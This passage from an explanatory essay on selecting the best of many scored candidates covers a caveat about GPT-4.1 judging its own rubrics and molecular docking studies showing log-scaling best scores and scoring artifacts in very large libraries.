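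GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, so the rubrics and the judgments may share faults. But the model in the last row also scored highest on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark. The experiments involve training, so they don't test best-of-N directly.

### Molecular docking

Chemists select from far larger pools than anyone does with language models. In drug discovery, a docking program fits a computer model of each molecule into the binding site of a protein and estimates how strongly the two would bind. The estimate is the score, and the strength of binding in a laboratory test is the true value. (Docking scores are energies, so lower is better. Here a higher score means a better one.)

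In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) compared a library of about 3 million in-stock molecules with libraries of more than a billion molecules that suppliers could make to order. The best scores improved in proportion to the logarithm of library size. Larger libraries also contained more artifacts, which are rare molecules that score well only because the scoring program misjudges them. The kind of artifact differed between proteins, but artifacts were to be expected for every protein.

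Liu, Mailhot and colleagues (2025) then tested the benefit of a larger library in the laboratory, in *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening*. They docked 1.7 billion molecules against the bacterial enzyme AmpC β-lactamase and tested 1,521 of them. Only 44 molecules were tested in an earlier screen of 99 million. The larger screen had twice the hit rate (the share of tested molecules that worked) and found more potent molecules. Hit rates also rose steadily with the docking score. The doubling is uncertain because they found that hit rates stabilize only after several hundred tests, far more than the 44 in the earlier screen.

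An exponential tail makes the best score grow with the logarithm of library size, and a normal tail looks similar over a limited range. With a power law of index 3, by contrast, a library 17 times as large would have a best score about 2.6 times as high. The docking scores therefore look light-tailed, and the hit rates suggest that true value was still rising with the score among the molecules tested.

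Artifacts can make the top-scoring molecule a bad choice even when almost all the scores follow a light-tailed pattern. Suppose one molecule in 10 million is an artifact that outscores every genuine binder. A library of 3 million would probably contain none, but a library of 1.7 billion would contain about 170, and the top-scoring molecule would be one of them. Chemists reduce this risk by filtering the top-ranked molecules and testing many of them, so the laboratory results do not measure how good the single top-scoring molecule would be.
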